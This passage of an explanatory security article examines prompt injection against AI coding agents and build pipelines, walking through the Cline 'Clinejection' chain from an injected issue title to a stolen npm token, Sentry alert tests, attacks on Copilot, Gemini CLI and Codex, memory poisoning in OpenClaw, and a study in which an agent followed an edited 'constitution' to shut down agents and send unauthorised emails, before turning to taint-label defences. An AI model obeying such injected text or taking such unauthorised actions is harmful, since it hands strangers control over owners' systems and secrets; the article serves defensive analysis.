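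The label may have been genuine, though. According to VPN Central, Tenet said it had used responsible-disclosure labels in its campaign. Hackread's *Agentjacking* describes a Tenet test with the same kind of false resolution and diagnostic command. The alerts reached Nutrient on the day Tenet contacted Sentry, six days before the date on Tenet's report, so an imitator would have had to know the method before it was public. Nutrient probably received one of Tenet's tests, but the sender is unconfirmed.

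If the package did come from Tenet, some descriptions of the campaign need correcting. According to VPN Central, Tenet said it had collected limited metadata and no secrets, but Nutrient and OSV both found that the packages sent all environment variables. Propelex says the tested organisations had consented, but Nutrient's security team plainly did not know it was part of a test.

Whoever sent the alerts failed at Nutrient, where the engineer was already suspicious and asked the agent about the command before anyone ran it. In a headless run, the agent would have had to identify the command as suspicious without his prompting.

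### When a monitoring tool seems to vouch for a stranger

In both *LogJack* and Tenet's tests, the agents trusted a stranger's text as much as the system that had stored it. Devstral accepted a fix because it appeared in the logs, and the agents in Tenet's tests accepted one because Sentry had returned it. But Sentry had only received and stored the report. The report's presence there is good evidence that someone submitted it, but not that it is true or that anyone at the company approved the command.

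People make this mistake too. Nutrient warns against trusting text, including support tickets and messages from automated builds, merely because an internal system displays it. A developer reading Sentry's website can ask a colleague whether the advice looks right, but an agent may have only the tool's response, in which a customer's words and Sentry's own guidance can look identical.

The problem gets worse when another model summarises the stored text. SecurityWeek describes a later Tenet attack involving Seer, Sentry's own AI agent. Seer read a false report, adopted the attacker's proposed fix as its own, and passed it to a coding agent that trusted Seer. The coding agent then ran the attacker's code. A developer who checked the source of the advice would have found Sentry's agent listed.

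## How can the title of a bug report reach a software release?

On 17 February 2026, someone published an unauthorised version of Cline, an open-source coding agent, on npm, the public registry for JavaScript packages. For about eight hours, people who installed Cline's command-line tool also got a second AI agent they hadn't asked for. The attacker published that version with a stolen access token, and the theft probably began with the title of a bug report.

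Cline's developers keep their code on GitHub, where anyone with a free account can report a fault by opening an issue. They also use GitHub Actions, which runs automated jobs called workflows. Each workflow runs on a temporary machine and is triggered by an event, such as a new issue or a set time of night. A workflow can also save files for other workflows to use, which makes them stages of a pipeline.

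### From an issue title to a shell command

On 21 December 2025, Cline added a workflow that started Claude as an agent to give the first response whenever someone opened an issue. In *Clinejection* (2026), the security researcher Adnan Khan lists the agent's tools, which let it read and write files, fetch web pages and run any shell command.

The workflow filled a prompt template with the issue's number, title and author. The prompt therefore included who wrote the title, information that the web shop's log job does not provide. But the username was only more text in the prompt and did not change what the agent could do.

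By default, Anthropic's software for running Claude in a workflow starts only for people who have permission to change the project's code, according to *PromptPwnd*, a report by Rein Daelman of Aikido Security. Cline had turned this check off, presumably because most bug reports come from people without that permission.

Khan tried an attack on a copy of the project, using Claude Opus 4.5, the same model that Cline used. A title that imitated an error message got the model to install a software package in every attempt, though Khan doesn't say how many attempts there were. A package can run its own script during installation, so the model had no chance to inspect the code first. The package's address also seemed to belong to Cline's project, but the code could be in a copy that a stranger controlled, and the workflow didn't check for this.

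Taken alone, the triage workflow looked fairly well contained. Its GitHub token could read but not change the code, and could write to issues. The only other secret the workflow could access was the key Cline used to pay for Claude. An intruder could have run up a bill or posted nonsense on the issue page, and the maintainers may have considered that an acceptable risk.

### From the triage workflow to the release workflow

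Every workflow starts on a fresh machine, so it would normally have to download the same packages for every run. To save time, GitHub lets workflows store files in a cache and retrieve them by a name, called a key. Cline's nightly release workflow fetched its packages this way, using a key computed from the operating system and a file listing the exact version of every package the project needs. According to a comment in the workflow, it would reuse the stored packages only if that file matched exactly.

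A matching key shows only that someone saved the files under the expected name, not which workflow saved them or whether they are the packages on the list. Like a label in a stream of text, the key is only as reliable as the people and programs that can write it.

The triage workflow could write to the same cache. Khan explains that all workflows on a project's main branch share one cache on GitHub, including workflows whose scripts never mention caching. A workflow can't overwrite an existing entry, but GitHub deletes the least recently used entries when the cache gets too large. An intruder in one workflow can therefore fill the cache until GitHub deletes the genuine entries, then save replacements under their keys. Until November 2025, GitHub made these deletions only once a day. It then began making them immediately, so an intruder could do all this within a single run.

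At about 2 a.m. UTC, the nightly workflow fetched the packages and published an early version of Cline. The workflow held tokens for npm and for two catalogues of editor extensions, the VS Code Marketplace and OpenVSX. Any code hidden among the packages could steal all three tokens.

Cline had protected its production releases better than its nightly ones. The production workflow did not use the cache, and a maintainer had to approve each release. But the nightly tokens could also publish production versions, because the two extension catalogues tie a token to a publisher rather than to an individual extension, and Cline used one npm package for both nightly and production versions.

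The approval step therefore covered only one of the two ways to publish a release. It was part of Cline's own workflow, and the registries were not involved in it. Someone with a nightly token could publish directly, and the maintainer who could refuse would never receive a request.

### From the first report to the unauthorised release

Khan reported the flaw to Cline on 1 January 2026, through GitHub's private reporting channel and by email. Khan wrote again on 8 January, messaged the chief executive on 18 January and tried a last time on 7 February, receiving a ticket number. Khan published the details on 9 February. Cline removed the vulnerable workflows within 30 minutes and started replacing its tokens.

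Cline replaced the tokens for the extension catalogues. For npm, according to its own *Postmortem* (2026), someone deleted the wrong token and left the exposed one active. Staff checked npm's page for managing the organisation's tokens and saw none active, but that page did not include the exposed one.

On 10 February, Khan received another warning by email from an anonymous person who claimed to have npm and OpenVSX credentials for Cline that still worked. Khan forwarded the message, and Cline replied the next day that it had revoked every token.

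At 11:26 UTC on 17 February, someone used the npm token to publish version 2.3.0. The only change from the previous release was an added script that installed OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent. Cline published a clean version at 19:23, marked 2.3.0 as deprecated seven minutes later and revoked the correct token.

Cline calls the addition benign because OpenClaw is a legitimate program. But Likhith (2026) warns in *Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected* that OpenClaw runs permanently in the background and can use the terminal and read the whole disk, so an attacker who gained control of it would have lasting access to the machine. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680*, Cline found no evidence that the release exposed users' data.

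Likhith's company, StepSecurity, flagged the release 14 minutes after it appeared. Earlier versions came with attestations, signed records that link a package to the source code and the workflow that produced it. Version 2.3.0 had none, and it came from an ordinary user account. The missing attestation revealed the attack to a company that was checking for one, but npm still accepted the package, and npm's installer kept delivering it.

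The sources disagree about how Cline published before the attack. Likhith says Cline published all earlier releases through "trusted publishing", in which npm accepts a package from an approved workflow without a long-lived token. But the security company Miggo's copy of Cline's advisory lists that method among the changes Cline made after the attack. Perhaps the production workflow already used it and the nightly one did not. Either way, an old token still worked alongside the safer method.

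### Did the attack reach 4,000 computers?

The usual figure for the damage, about 4,000 downloads, comes from Likhith and fits the package's normal traffic. The AI Incident Database includes an estimate by the security company Socket of around 90,000 downloads a week, or about 4,300 in an average eight hours.

The number of developers who ended up with OpenClaw is probably lower than the 4,000 downloads, because automated builds often download the same package many times, security scanners fetch new releases to inspect them, and some people configure npm not to run installation scripts. None of the sources gives the actual number.

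The attack could have been much larger. Cline's editor extensions had passed five million installations, and many editors update extensions automatically. Cline says the release never affected the extensions. If the person who took the npm token also had the other two tokens, as the anonymous email partly suggests, users of the extensions were exposed until Cline replaced the tokens in February.

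### What investigators know about the theft

Most retellings present the route from issue title to stolen token as fact. The evidence for it is good but has gaps.

Michael Bargury, another security researcher, searched a public archive of GitHub activity. His *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (2026) reports that on 28 January an unknown account opened an issue with an injected title on Cline's real project. The account closed the issue five minutes later and changed the title to "user error". GitHub no longer shows the account.

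That was 12 days before Khan's disclosure, so the attacker did not get the idea from it. The attacker probably got it from Khan's public test copy of the project, which contained similar test issues from 2 January. Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) dates the exploitation to eight days after the disclosure, but only the npm release fits that date.

Between 31 January and 3 February, Cline's nightly workflows failed in an unusual way. Khan recognised the failures as a sign of cache tampering, possibly with a demonstration tool Khan had released earlier. Khan calls the triage workflow the most obvious way in, but considers it unclear whether the intruder used it.

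Investigators have established that the flaw existed, that someone tried to exploit it on the real project, that the cache showed signs of tampering soon afterwards, and that the attacker published with the npm token Cline had failed to revoke. They presume that the agent obeyed the January title, that its run altered the cache, and that the same person returned in February. Bargury has high confidence in the whole chain, while Cline describes the cache route as one an attacker could have used.

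The presumption is reasonable because the route leads to the token that the attacker used. A record of which workflow saved each cache entry could confirm or refute the route's middle step.

### The same weakness at Google, Anthropic, GitHub and OpenAI

Large AI developers made mistakes similar to those of Cline, a small company that ignored a warning. Daelman described the general pattern in December 2025, the same month Cline added its workflow. A project puts strangers' text into a prompt, gives the agent privileged tools, and leaves secrets where the agent can reach them. Daelman found this pattern in Google's project for Gemini CLI, a coding agent, and says it affected at least five Fortune 500 companies. Aikido sells a scanner that looks for the problem.

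In April 2026, the security engineer Aonan Guan, working with Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University, disclosed "Comment and Control", an attack on three vendors' agents. ThreatCluster's *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft* (2026) reproduces Guan's account. In November, Worty and Madder, two researchers at the security company Depi, described a similar route into the release process of OpenAI's Codex in *Backdooring the next release of Codex through GitHub Action pipeline exploit chaining* (2026).

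| Agent | Reported by | Who could write the input | What the attacker could reach | What the vendor changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini CLI's issue triage | Daelman | Anyone who opened an issue | A Gemini key, a Google Cloud token and a GitHub token that could edit issues and code proposals | Google patched the workflow within four days |
| Claude Code Security Review | Guan | Anyone who proposed a code change, where the project gave the review access to secrets | An Anthropic key and a GitHub token | Anthropic blocked one command and added warnings to the documentation |
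| Gemini CLI Action | Guan | Anyone who opened or commented on an issue | A Gemini key | Google added protective wording to the prompt |
| GitHub Copilot Agent | Guan | Anyone who opened an issue that a user then assigned to Copilot | Several GitHub and Copilot tokens | GitHub called it an architectural limitation and said it was exploring restrictions |
| Codex's issue labeler | Worty and Madder | Anyone who opened an issue | Two workflow tokens, held by another process on the same machine | OpenAI replaced the agent with a model call that has no command tools |

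Google's triage workflow had two protections that Cline's lacked. It passed the issue's title to the agent through an environment variable, which prevents the title from becoming part of a shell command. It also limited the agent to a few commands, mainly for viewing, editing and commenting on issues. Neither protection was enough, because the title still reached the model and the agent could still edit a public issue. An agent with that permission can put a secret in the issue, as Daelman showed in a private copy of the project with test credentials. A short list of permitted commands helps only if none of them can publish secrets the agent can access.

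In the Copilot attack, a person had to assign the issue before the agent would start. That person saw an innocent request because the attacker's instructions were in a part of the text that GitHub leaves out of the displayed page but includes in what the agent receives.

GitHub had also added three technical barriers to Copilot: it hid secrets from the commands the agent ran, scanned outgoing code for anything that looked like a credential, and restricted network access. Guan got past all of them. The network restriction, for example, had to allow traffic to GitHub because the agent delivers its work there, and an attacker can also read a public project on GitHub.

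### What the vendors' fixes left in place

Anthropic rated the flaw in its review tool 9.4 out of 10 for severity and said that the tool "is not designed to be hardened against prompt injection". By default, GitHub withholds secrets from workflows started by outside code proposals, so only projects that had overridden this default were exposed to strangers. The fix blocked only one command. According to SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*, Guan did not attempt a full bypass but thinks a modified attack would work in principle, because the agent still has far more tools than a review needs. Guan makes a similar objection to Google's new prompt wording, which left the Gemini agent's tools unchanged.

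OpenAI made a more fundamental change. Choosing a label for an issue doesn't require a shell. Without one, the worst a model can do is choose a wrong label, which a maintainer can correct. Antipov (2026) reports in *Песочница Codex не удержала ИИ-агента* that OpenAI paid Depi an initial $1,000 and that nobody has found an infected version of the official Codex package.

Accounts differ on how close Depi came to producing a release. Worty and Madder write that they gained control over what OpenAI could publish on npm. Their route, which resembles the one at Cline, leads from an issue to the agent, out of the agent's sandbox, and through the shared cache into a workflow with broader permissions. But Antipov points out that Depi ran its commands and extracted tokens only in its own test environment. Depi also gave the agent's sandbox permission to write files, while OpenAI's public settings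 made it read-only. In June 2026, GitHub had also restricted cache writes by workflows that untrusted events start, so whether the cache step works depends on each workflow's exact permissions. Depi showed that several of the steps could work, but not that the whole attack worked against OpenAI.

The last link still matters for the remedy that Cline chose. Codex used trusted publishing, so there was no long-lived npm token to steal. Depi planned to take control of an approved workflow and publish from there. If that had worked, the malicious package could have come with a genuine attestation, and StepSecurity's warning sign would have been missing. Such an attestation identifies the workflow that built a package, but not the stranger whose text influenced an earlier stage.

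### The model's share of the blame

The model at Cline gave outsiders a new way to attack the release process. Previously, an outsider needed a code contribution, a maintainer's account or a mistake in a build script. Khan argues that agents with broad tools make such attacks easier, because opening an issue is enough. Without an agent, the title would have been just text for a maintainer to read. Claude Opus 4.5 followed the instructions injected in the title every time Khan tried it, and a model that refused would have stopped the attack at its first step.

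One can also treat the case as ordinary build security. Snyk describes it as a combination of known weaknesses, with no new technique. Whoever ran the account that attacked Cline seems to have seen it that way too. According to Bargury, they spent the previous day on a test project of the software company New Relic, where they hid a command in the name of a code branch. The workflow there involved no model. It pasted the branch name into a shell command, and the shell would then run the hidden command.

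Attackers still use that older method on a large scale. *What the GitHub Actions issue-injection campaign means* (Owen, 2026) reports that the security company Radware found at least 83 malicious issues, code proposals and comments on 61 public projects, most of them posted within 43 minutes on 1 September. The hidden commands could run only where a workflow pasted the text into shell code, and Radware found evidence that they ran in two cases.

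Passing the text as a value, as Google did in its triage workflow, stops shell injection but not prompt injection. Current models resist far more attacks than Opus 4.5 did, but in 2026 Worty and Madder still got Codex to run commands from the text of an issue.

On balance, the attacker could get in because the model was easy to fool, but a stranger's title could lead to a production release because of the way Cline's build system was set up. If the triage agent had had no shell, the same model might have written nothing worse than a foolish reply. If the agent had kept its shell but the nightly workflow had not used the shared cache, the intruder would have got only a key for Claude and limited access to issues. If nightly versions had had a separate npm package and token, the theft could have compromised only those versions. And if Cline had revoked the right token on 9 February, the unauthorised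 release on 17 February would not have happened.

None of these measures required a better model, and Khan recommended the first three in the disclosure. The confused deputy was an AI agent, but its owner had decided what it could access. On 1 January, before anyone is known to have used the attack route, Cline could have closed it by deleting the triage workflow. Cline acted on the report 39 days later, and the work took half an hour.

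## What changes when a pipeline runs on a schedule and keeps state?

The route into Cline's release probably went through a cache, where an agent that handled bug reports could leave files for a nightly job to load. Many scheduled pipelines work similarly, with one run saving notes, settings or code that the next run loads with nobody present to check where they came from.

Suppose the web shop's administrator wants the nightly job to keep track of recurring faults. Each run adds its findings to `notes.md`, and the next night's run includes that file in the prompt. Text that a visitor put in the log can then remain in `notes.md`, and in later prompts, after the log is gone.

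### Permissions granted in advance

The administrator has to settle the nightly job's permissions without knowing what the agent will have read by half past two in the morning.

Anthropic offers several settings for headless runs of Claude Code. In `dontAsk` mode, the agent can use only read-only commands and whatever the owner has listed. In `acceptEdits` mode, it can also write files and run common file commands such as `mv` and `cp`. In auto mode, a classifier reviews most actions instead of the owner. Scheduled jobs can also use `--permission-prompts none`, in which case the model is told that nobody can approve a refused request and that it should not try again.

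Claude Code can list these refusals at the end of a run if the owner chooses a structured output format. The list is worth keeping, because a sudden request for permission to change access rights during a log-summary job would be a sign of injection. A script that saves only the model's written answer discards the list.

Permissions granted this way are still ambient authority. A rule that lets the agent restart the server also allows a restart prompted by something a visitor wrote.

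A headless run of Claude Code also skips the usual question about whether to trust a folder. It runs the project's hooks (commands that start automatically at set points in a session) and connects to the outside tools listed in the project's settings, even if the owner has never trusted the folder. Anthropic recommends the `--bare` option for scripts and plans to make it the default for headless runs. This option ignores the hooks, plugins, memory and instruction files that Claude Code would otherwise load.

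Attackers have already used hooks. *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* (Trent, 2026) describes malware that added a start-up hook to Claude Code's settings. The hook can remain after the user removes the infected package, because the settings are stored elsewhere.

OpenClaw, the agent that Cline's unauthorised release installed, can pause a scheduled job when a command needs the owner's approval. According to OpenClaw's *Automation payloads*, the software sends a request to the owner's connected devices or channels. If the owner answers "Always allow", OpenClaw doesn't request approval again in later runs of the job unless the owner revokes the permission. A decision about one night's command therefore also applies on later nights, when the agent may have read something quite different.

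### Output that nobody reads

The nightly job saves its report to a file, so cron mails the administrator only error messages. OpenClaw's *Automations* lists three options for a job's output: sending it to a chat channel, posting it to a web address, or not sending it.

OpenClaw tells the model in a fresh scheduled session that nobody is present to clarify or approve anything, and that it should reply `NO_REPLY` if there is nothing to do, in which case the owner receives no message. This makes sense for a job that runs many times a day, since people soon stop reading messages that report no problem. However, a successful injection could also include an instruction to stay silent. The scheduler can raise an alert when a run fails, but a run that carries out a stranger's request and ends normally doesn't count as a failure.

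### How always-on agents wake up

An always-on agent can act without waiting for a message. OpenClaw's *Heartbeat* describes a periodic wake-up, every 30 minutes by default or every hour with some Anthropic logins. The wake-up prompt tells the agent to follow a short checklist if it has one, and not to repeat tasks from earlier chats.

By default, this happens in the agent's main session, the continuing conversation in which the owner gives it instructions. The model therefore receives the earlier conversation along with the prompt, which arrives as a user message. Nous Research's *Session Heartbeats (/heartbeat)* describes nearly the same arrangement for another agent, Hermes.

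OpenClaw's owners can also schedule separate jobs. A job can start a fresh session each time or use a named session that keeps its context between runs. OpenClaw suggests a named session for work that builds on previous summaries. A scheduled script can also save up to 16 kilobytes of data for its next run.

*Mind Your HEARTBEAT! Claw Background Execution Inherently Enables Silent Memory Pollution* (2026) examined the version of OpenClaw from 24 January 2026, in which the agent's wake-ups shared a session with the owner. Text that the agent read during a wake-up could enter the conversation, and the agent could later save it to long-term memory without the owner noticing. A fix proposed in February would delete uneventful wake-ups from the conversation, but those in which the agent had read something would still share the owner's session.

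OpenClaw can now start a fresh session for every wake-up, but the owner has to turn this on. Its documentation describes results that the agent doesn't show the owner but keeps as context for the owner's next message. Something the agent read at 4 a.m. that the owner never saw can therefore affect its answer at 9 a.m.

### What one run leaves for the next

Coding agents keep much of their lasting state in ordinary text files. *Bad Memory* (2026) lists `CLAUDE.md` for Claude Code, `AGENTS.md` for Codex and `SOUL.md` for OpenClaw. A project's instruction file might tell the agent how to run the tests or which folders to leave alone. The owner can open and correct the file, but it doesn't show which sentences the owner wrote and which an agent copied from elsewhere.

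| What the next run loads | Who can change it | What the next run can find out |
|---|---|---|
| Memory file | The owner, the agent, and any program with the same rights | The file's owner and date, but not the origin of each sentence |
| Instruction file in a repository | Anyone whose change the project accepts, and programs that can edit the local copy | Who committed each line, if something checks the version history |
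| Summary from an earlier run | The earlier model, influenced by everyone whose text it read | Which job wrote it, but not whose text shaped it |
| Installed plugin | Its publisher, or anyone who takes over its repository | Whether it matches a reviewed version, if the agent checks the files |
| Answer from a plugin's remote server | Whoever runs the server | Which server sent it, but not whether anyone reviewed it |

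*Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens* (2026) contains 60 test tasks in which an attacker influences an agent's stored state. The agents keep their memory and configuration in plain files and don't check whether anyone has altered them. In some tasks, a user asks the agent to process an email or a project's documentation containing a short line that looks like a setting, and the agent treats the line as information and saves it in a summary. In others, a skill (a package of instructions and scripts for the agent) writes to the memory file directly, so the model has no chance to refuse.

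The same collection includes an ordinary request that goes wrong without any text from a stranger. A user asks the agent to read a configuration file and save the key findings to its notes, and the agent saves the passwords too. Every later run that loads the notes has those passwords in its input, where a successful injection could reach them.

A stored summary can also make a stranger's request look like the owner's. In a scenario from *Sleeper Channels and Provenance Gates* (2026), only the owner of an agent may create scheduled jobs. An attacker emails a tip about a daily health check, including a web address the attacker controls, and the agent saves a summary. Days later, the owner asks the agent to set up the check that the email mentioned. The agent creates the job with the attacker's address in it, and the software treats the whole request as the owner's. This satisfies the permission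 rule because the owner asked for the job, even though the attacker chose the address.

### A stranger's constitution

*Agents of Chaos*, a study from February 2026, documents what can happen when an agent's memory points to something that others can edit. In one test, a non-owner persuaded an agent called Ash to help write a "constitution". Ash saved a link to the document in its memory file, but the document was on GitHub, where the non-owner could still change it.

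The non-owner then added instructions, and Ash followed them. It tried to shut down other agents, removed people from a chat server and sent unauthorised emails. It also shared the constitution with another agent without being asked.

The test shows that this kind of control is possible, but not how often it would succeed. It also shows that a simple defence can fail. If the owner had compared the memory file with the previous day's copy, they would have seen no change in the link, because only the linked document had changed.

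### Plugin4Shell

A standard protection against such changes in software development is to review one exact version of a plugin and pin it by recording its commit hash, a 40-character string that identifies a single snapshot of the code. The agent should then install that snapshot even if the plugin's publisher later changes the project.

*Plugin4Shell*, a report that the security company AIR published on 17 September 2026, showed that four major coding agents (Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI) did not enforce their pins. They requested the approved snapshot from Git, the program that manages versions of code, but never checked that Git had put that snapshot on the disk.

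Git can interpret the same name in more than one way, so someone who controlled a plugin's repository could make the request deliver different code. The agent would install that code and report that it had installed the approved version. Cline's nightly workflow similarly relied on the name of a cache entry. Constantin (2026) explains in *Plugin4Shell*, an article for The Next Web, that one line of code fixes the plugin problem by comparing what is on the disk with the pin and stopping if they differ.

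Claude Code and Codex update plugins automatically by default, according to Trent, so an attacker who controlled the repository of an installed, harmless plugin could replace it without the victim clicking anything. Gaining that control is plausible, since AIR had earlier reported hijacked repositories behind 925 skills, which affected 134,000 agents.

AIR told the vendors about the flaw in June. Anthropic fixed it in Claude Code 2.1.179, and OpenAI fixed it in Codex 0.146.0. By 21 September, Microsoft had not released a fix for Copilot, and Google had decided not to fix Gemini CLI because it was retiring the program. A scheduled job on a neglected server may keep running a vulnerable version for a long time, because nobody opens the program and sees that it needs an update.

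AIR sells a plugin marketplace and says its customers were not affected. Its headline figure of millions of affected agents refers to vulnerable agents, not known victims. Still, AIR has a good argument that a marketplace can't solve this alone. A marketplace can review the code and record the right hash, but only the agent can check what it has installed.

Even a verified pin covers only the plugin's own files. Red Hat (2026) points out that a plugin can connect the agent to a remote server, whose operator can change the server's answers without a new version or a review. The files on disk would still match the pin.

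### Labelling a session or each stored item

An agent could keep better track of its memory with taint labels, which record a source and carry over to everything derived from it. An integrity label says how far data can be trusted, and a confidentiality label says who may see it. The designer has to decide what the labels apply to.

Zou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *AgentKernel*, a design for an operating-system layer that controls agents, compare labels for a whole session with labels for each item in memory. In their example, a session contains a user's preference, a private email and an excerpt from a web page. If the session has a single label, it must take the worse value of each part:

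```
user preference:    trusted,    public
private email:      trusted,    secret
web page excerpt:   untrusted,  public
whole session:      untrusted,  secret
```

The user's preference is now labelled untrusted and secret, although it was neither. A single web page makes everything the agent learned that day unusable for trusted work. In return, the label covers every influence within the session. If the web page affected the model's summary of the email, that summary is already labelled untrusted.

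AgentKernel labels each item separately, in five steps:

1. It divides the conversation into passages with known sources.
2. It picks out the items that might go into memory.
3. It determines which passages support each item.
4. It searches for the least restrictive label whose sources still support the item, within a set limit on lost usefulness.
5. It stores that label, or several if none is stricter than the others.

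The fifth step matters when a fact has more than one source. If a delivery date appears in both the private email and the web page, the agent could treat it as trusted but secret, or as public but untrusted, and neither label is stricter in both respects.

This keeps far more of the memory usable, but it can label an item as more trustworthy than it is. Zou and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker might write text that blurs the boundary between a trusted passage and an untrusted one. They accept the risk because AgentKernel separately limits which files and network addresses each tool can reach. Their argument rests on the design, so it doesn't show how often the labels would be wrong.

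A further difficulty with the third step is that a passage can influence an item without supporting it. Suppose text on a web page causes the model to save only the part of an email that suits an attacker. The item looks trusted because every saved word comes from the email, even though the attacker determined what was left out. A session label would cover this case. NeuroTaint, a research system, tries to track what influences a model, even across sessions, but an ordinary notes file contains no such record.

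### Monday's note and Tuesday's repair

On Monday, a visitor to the web shop requests a page whose name reads like part of a maintenance record. The agent writes in `notes.md` that a certain error keeps occurring and has a known repair, but it runs no harmful command. On Tuesday, the same error occurs, and the agent finds the repair in its notes and runs it, following the instructions in the administrator's prompt.

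Neither night looks suspicious on its own. A classifier that checks commands has nothing to block on Monday, and one that scans the log may find nothing on Tuesday. The notes belong to `deploy` and read like the job's own findings. If the server deletes Monday's log before anyone investigates, the visitor's original request is lost with it.

Memory also changes the arithmetic of repeated attacks. Suppose a visitor tries once a night, and each attempt has a 0.21% chance of planting a note that lasts, the failure rate that OpenAI measured for GPT-6 Astra. If the attempts are independent, the chance that the notes are compromised by the hundredth night is:

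```
1 - 0.9979^100  ≈  0.19
```

The risk on that night would be 0.21% for a job without memory and 19% for a job that keeps its notes. The chance of planting a note may be higher than 0.21%, because saving a sentence looks less dangerous than running a command.

Session labels would mark everything in `notes.md` as untrusted, because every run reads the log. Each new note would also inherit the label from the old ones. The labels would be accurate, but they wouldn't help the agent decide which repairs to run. If the agent refused to act on untrusted notes, it would never use its memory for a repair.

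If each item had its own label, a repair that the administrator had added by hand could stay trusted, while one supported only by a log line would not. The agent could run the first and mention the second in its report. This works only if Monday's run correctly traced the second repair to the visitor's request, but `cut` and `sed` had already removed most of what would identify that request.

The administrator could instead use a separate file for each level of trust. The first would contain approved repairs and belong to another account, in a folder that `deploy` can read but not change. The agent would save its own observations in a second file, which every run would treat like the log. A useful repair that the agent discovered at night would have to wait until the administrator checked it and copied it into the first file.

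File permissions would then keep visitors' words out of the approved list, however persuasive they were. But the model would still read both files as one input, so it could act on a visitor's words instead of the list unless something outside the model controlled which repairs could run.

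## Can the operating system track where data in a shell command came from?

In the nightly job, `cut` and `sed` remove most of the evidence that a line came from a visitor. A taint label stored outside the text could survive both commands. The operating system is a natural place to keep such labels, because every stage needs the kernel to open a file, write to a pipe or contact another machine.

### Taint mode in Perl

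The scripting language Perl has a taint mode that tracks outside data while a script runs. According to Perl's security manual, it marks command-line arguments, environment variables and everything the script reads from files or standard input as tainted. If any value in an expression is tainted, Perl generally treats the result as tainted too.

Suppose the web shop's administrator writes a script that deletes old pages by name:

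```
$page = <STDIN>;             # tainted
$path = "/srv/www/$page";    # tainted too
unlink $path;                # Perl stops the script here
```

Perl blocks the use of tainted data in any command that starts a shell or changes files, directories or processes, such as `unlink`, which deletes a file. The script can still print tainted text or open a file with a tainted name for reading.

To clear the mark, the programmer matches the value against a pattern and keeps the part that fits:

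```
if ($page =~ /^([a-z-]+)$/) { $page = $1; }    # no longer tainted
```

This pattern accepts only lowercase letters and hyphens, so nobody can use a slash to reach another folder. But a pattern that accepts any text would also clear the mark, because Perl leaves the choice of pattern to the programmer. Even a strict pattern checks only the form of the name, so a stranger's request to delete `index` would pass. Perl's developers describe taint mode as "intended to prevent stupid mistakes, not to remove the need for thought".

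If a Perl script sent the error log to a model and read the answer through a pipe, Perl would mark the answer as tainted, like any other input, and block the script from passing it to a shell. This would be sensible, since visitors wrote part of the log. But Perl would also block the answer if the model had read only the administrator's own text, because the mark means only that the data came from outside the script.

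The marks also exist only in the memory of one running script, so when the script prints tainted text into a pipe, the next program receives the text without the marks.

### Denning's lattice

To follow data through many programs, a system needs several labels and a rule for combining them. Denning (1976), in *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow*, supplied the mathematics that such systems still use. The model starts with a set of labels and an order that determines where data may go. In today's usual notation:

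```
A ⊑ B    data labelled A may flow to a place labelled B
A ⊔ B    the lowest label that both A and B may flow to
```

`A ⊔ B` is the join of the two labels. A set of labels in which every pair has a join, and also a highest label below both, is a lattice. Denning's main rule is that derived data carries the join of its inputs. If a program computes a result *f* from the values *a₁* to *aₙ*, then:

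```
label(f(a₁, ..., aₙ)) = label(a₁) ⊔ ... ⊔ label(aₙ)
```

A label can have separate parts for confidentiality and integrity. Suppose that public ⊑ secret and trusted ⊑ untrusted. The join then takes the more restrictive value of each part:

```
(public, untrusted) ⊔ (secret, trusted) = (secret, untrusted)
```

This is why one web page and one private email made the whole session untrusted and secret in AgentKernel's example. "Untrusted" ranks above "trusted" because the order describes where data may flow. Adding trusted text to an untrusted file does no harm, but adding a stranger's text to the list of approved repairs could do a lot.

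A label can also be a set of properties. In one of Denning's examples, a system holds medical, financial and criminal records, and a report that combines medical and financial information may go only to places cleared for both.

If the destination has a fixed label, the system must refuse any flow that the order forbids. If the label can change, the system raises it to match the new contents. Because the order is transitive, a sequence of steps is safe whenever each step is, so a monitor can check operations one at a time without searching the history of earlier ones.

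Some information flows without any copying. Denning's example is a conditional statement:

```
if a = 0 then b := 0
```

If `b` was not zero beforehand, anyone who looks at it afterwards can tell whether `a` was zero, even when the assignment never ran. Perl's taint mode misses this kind of flow. When a script uses a tainted value to choose between two fixed phrases, Perl leaves the chosen phrase untainted.

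The same thing happens constantly in a language model, where a log line can determine which command the model writes without appearing in the command. The operating system can't tell from outside the model which of the agent's inputs influenced a command, so the safe assumption is that everything the agent writes depends on everything it has read.

### Labels that only accumulate

A join never lowers a label, so an agent that keeps reading may eventually be unable to publish anything or edit a trusted file. Researchers call this label creep. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes the extreme case, where every piece of data has the label "everything", so the labels no longer distinguish anything.

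*The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) measured label creep in a simulator, varying the number of agents, their connections and their tools. Some features of the layout had a rank correlation of up to 0.96 with the loss of usefulness, where 1 would be a perfect match. An owner can therefore reduce label creep by dividing the work sensibly, but no simulated design prevented it entirely. The simulation doesn't show how much work a real scheduled job would lose.

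The system therefore needs a way to lower labels deliberately. Declassification makes confidential data available to more people, and endorsement makes untrusted data count as trusted. Clearing a mark with a pattern in Perl is an endorsement. An agent may have good reason to follow outside documentation or to release a specific fact from a private file. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026), a survey, concludes that cautious label tracking can make agents unusable unless someone devises safe, automatic rules for such exceptions.

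Each exception is also a way around the labels. If the agent could endorse any log line it judged harmless, a stranger would only have to persuade the agent, which is the problem the labels were supposed to solve. The decision therefore has to be made by a fixed check or a person. For example, the web shop's administrator endorses a useful repair by copying it from the agent's notes into the approved file.

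A system can also discard labels at set times. *AgentLoupe* (2026) describes a tool that records which agent actions led to which events in the operating system. The tool starts a new chain of labels for each independent prompt and blocks labels from other sessions. This keeps labels from piling up, but in the nightly job it would probably break the link between Monday's note and Tuesday's repair.

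### How Tether tests a command before keeping its effects

Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues (2026), in *Tether*, present a monitor that tracks labels through ordinary shell commands. The team comes from Google DeepMind, Google and two American universities. A monitor can't reliably predict what a command will do from its text, since a short command may start a script that opens any file. Running the command to find out could cause the very damage the monitor should prevent. Tether gets around this by running each command in a disposable copy of the file system:

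1. The command sees the usual files, but Linux stores its changes in a temporary layer.
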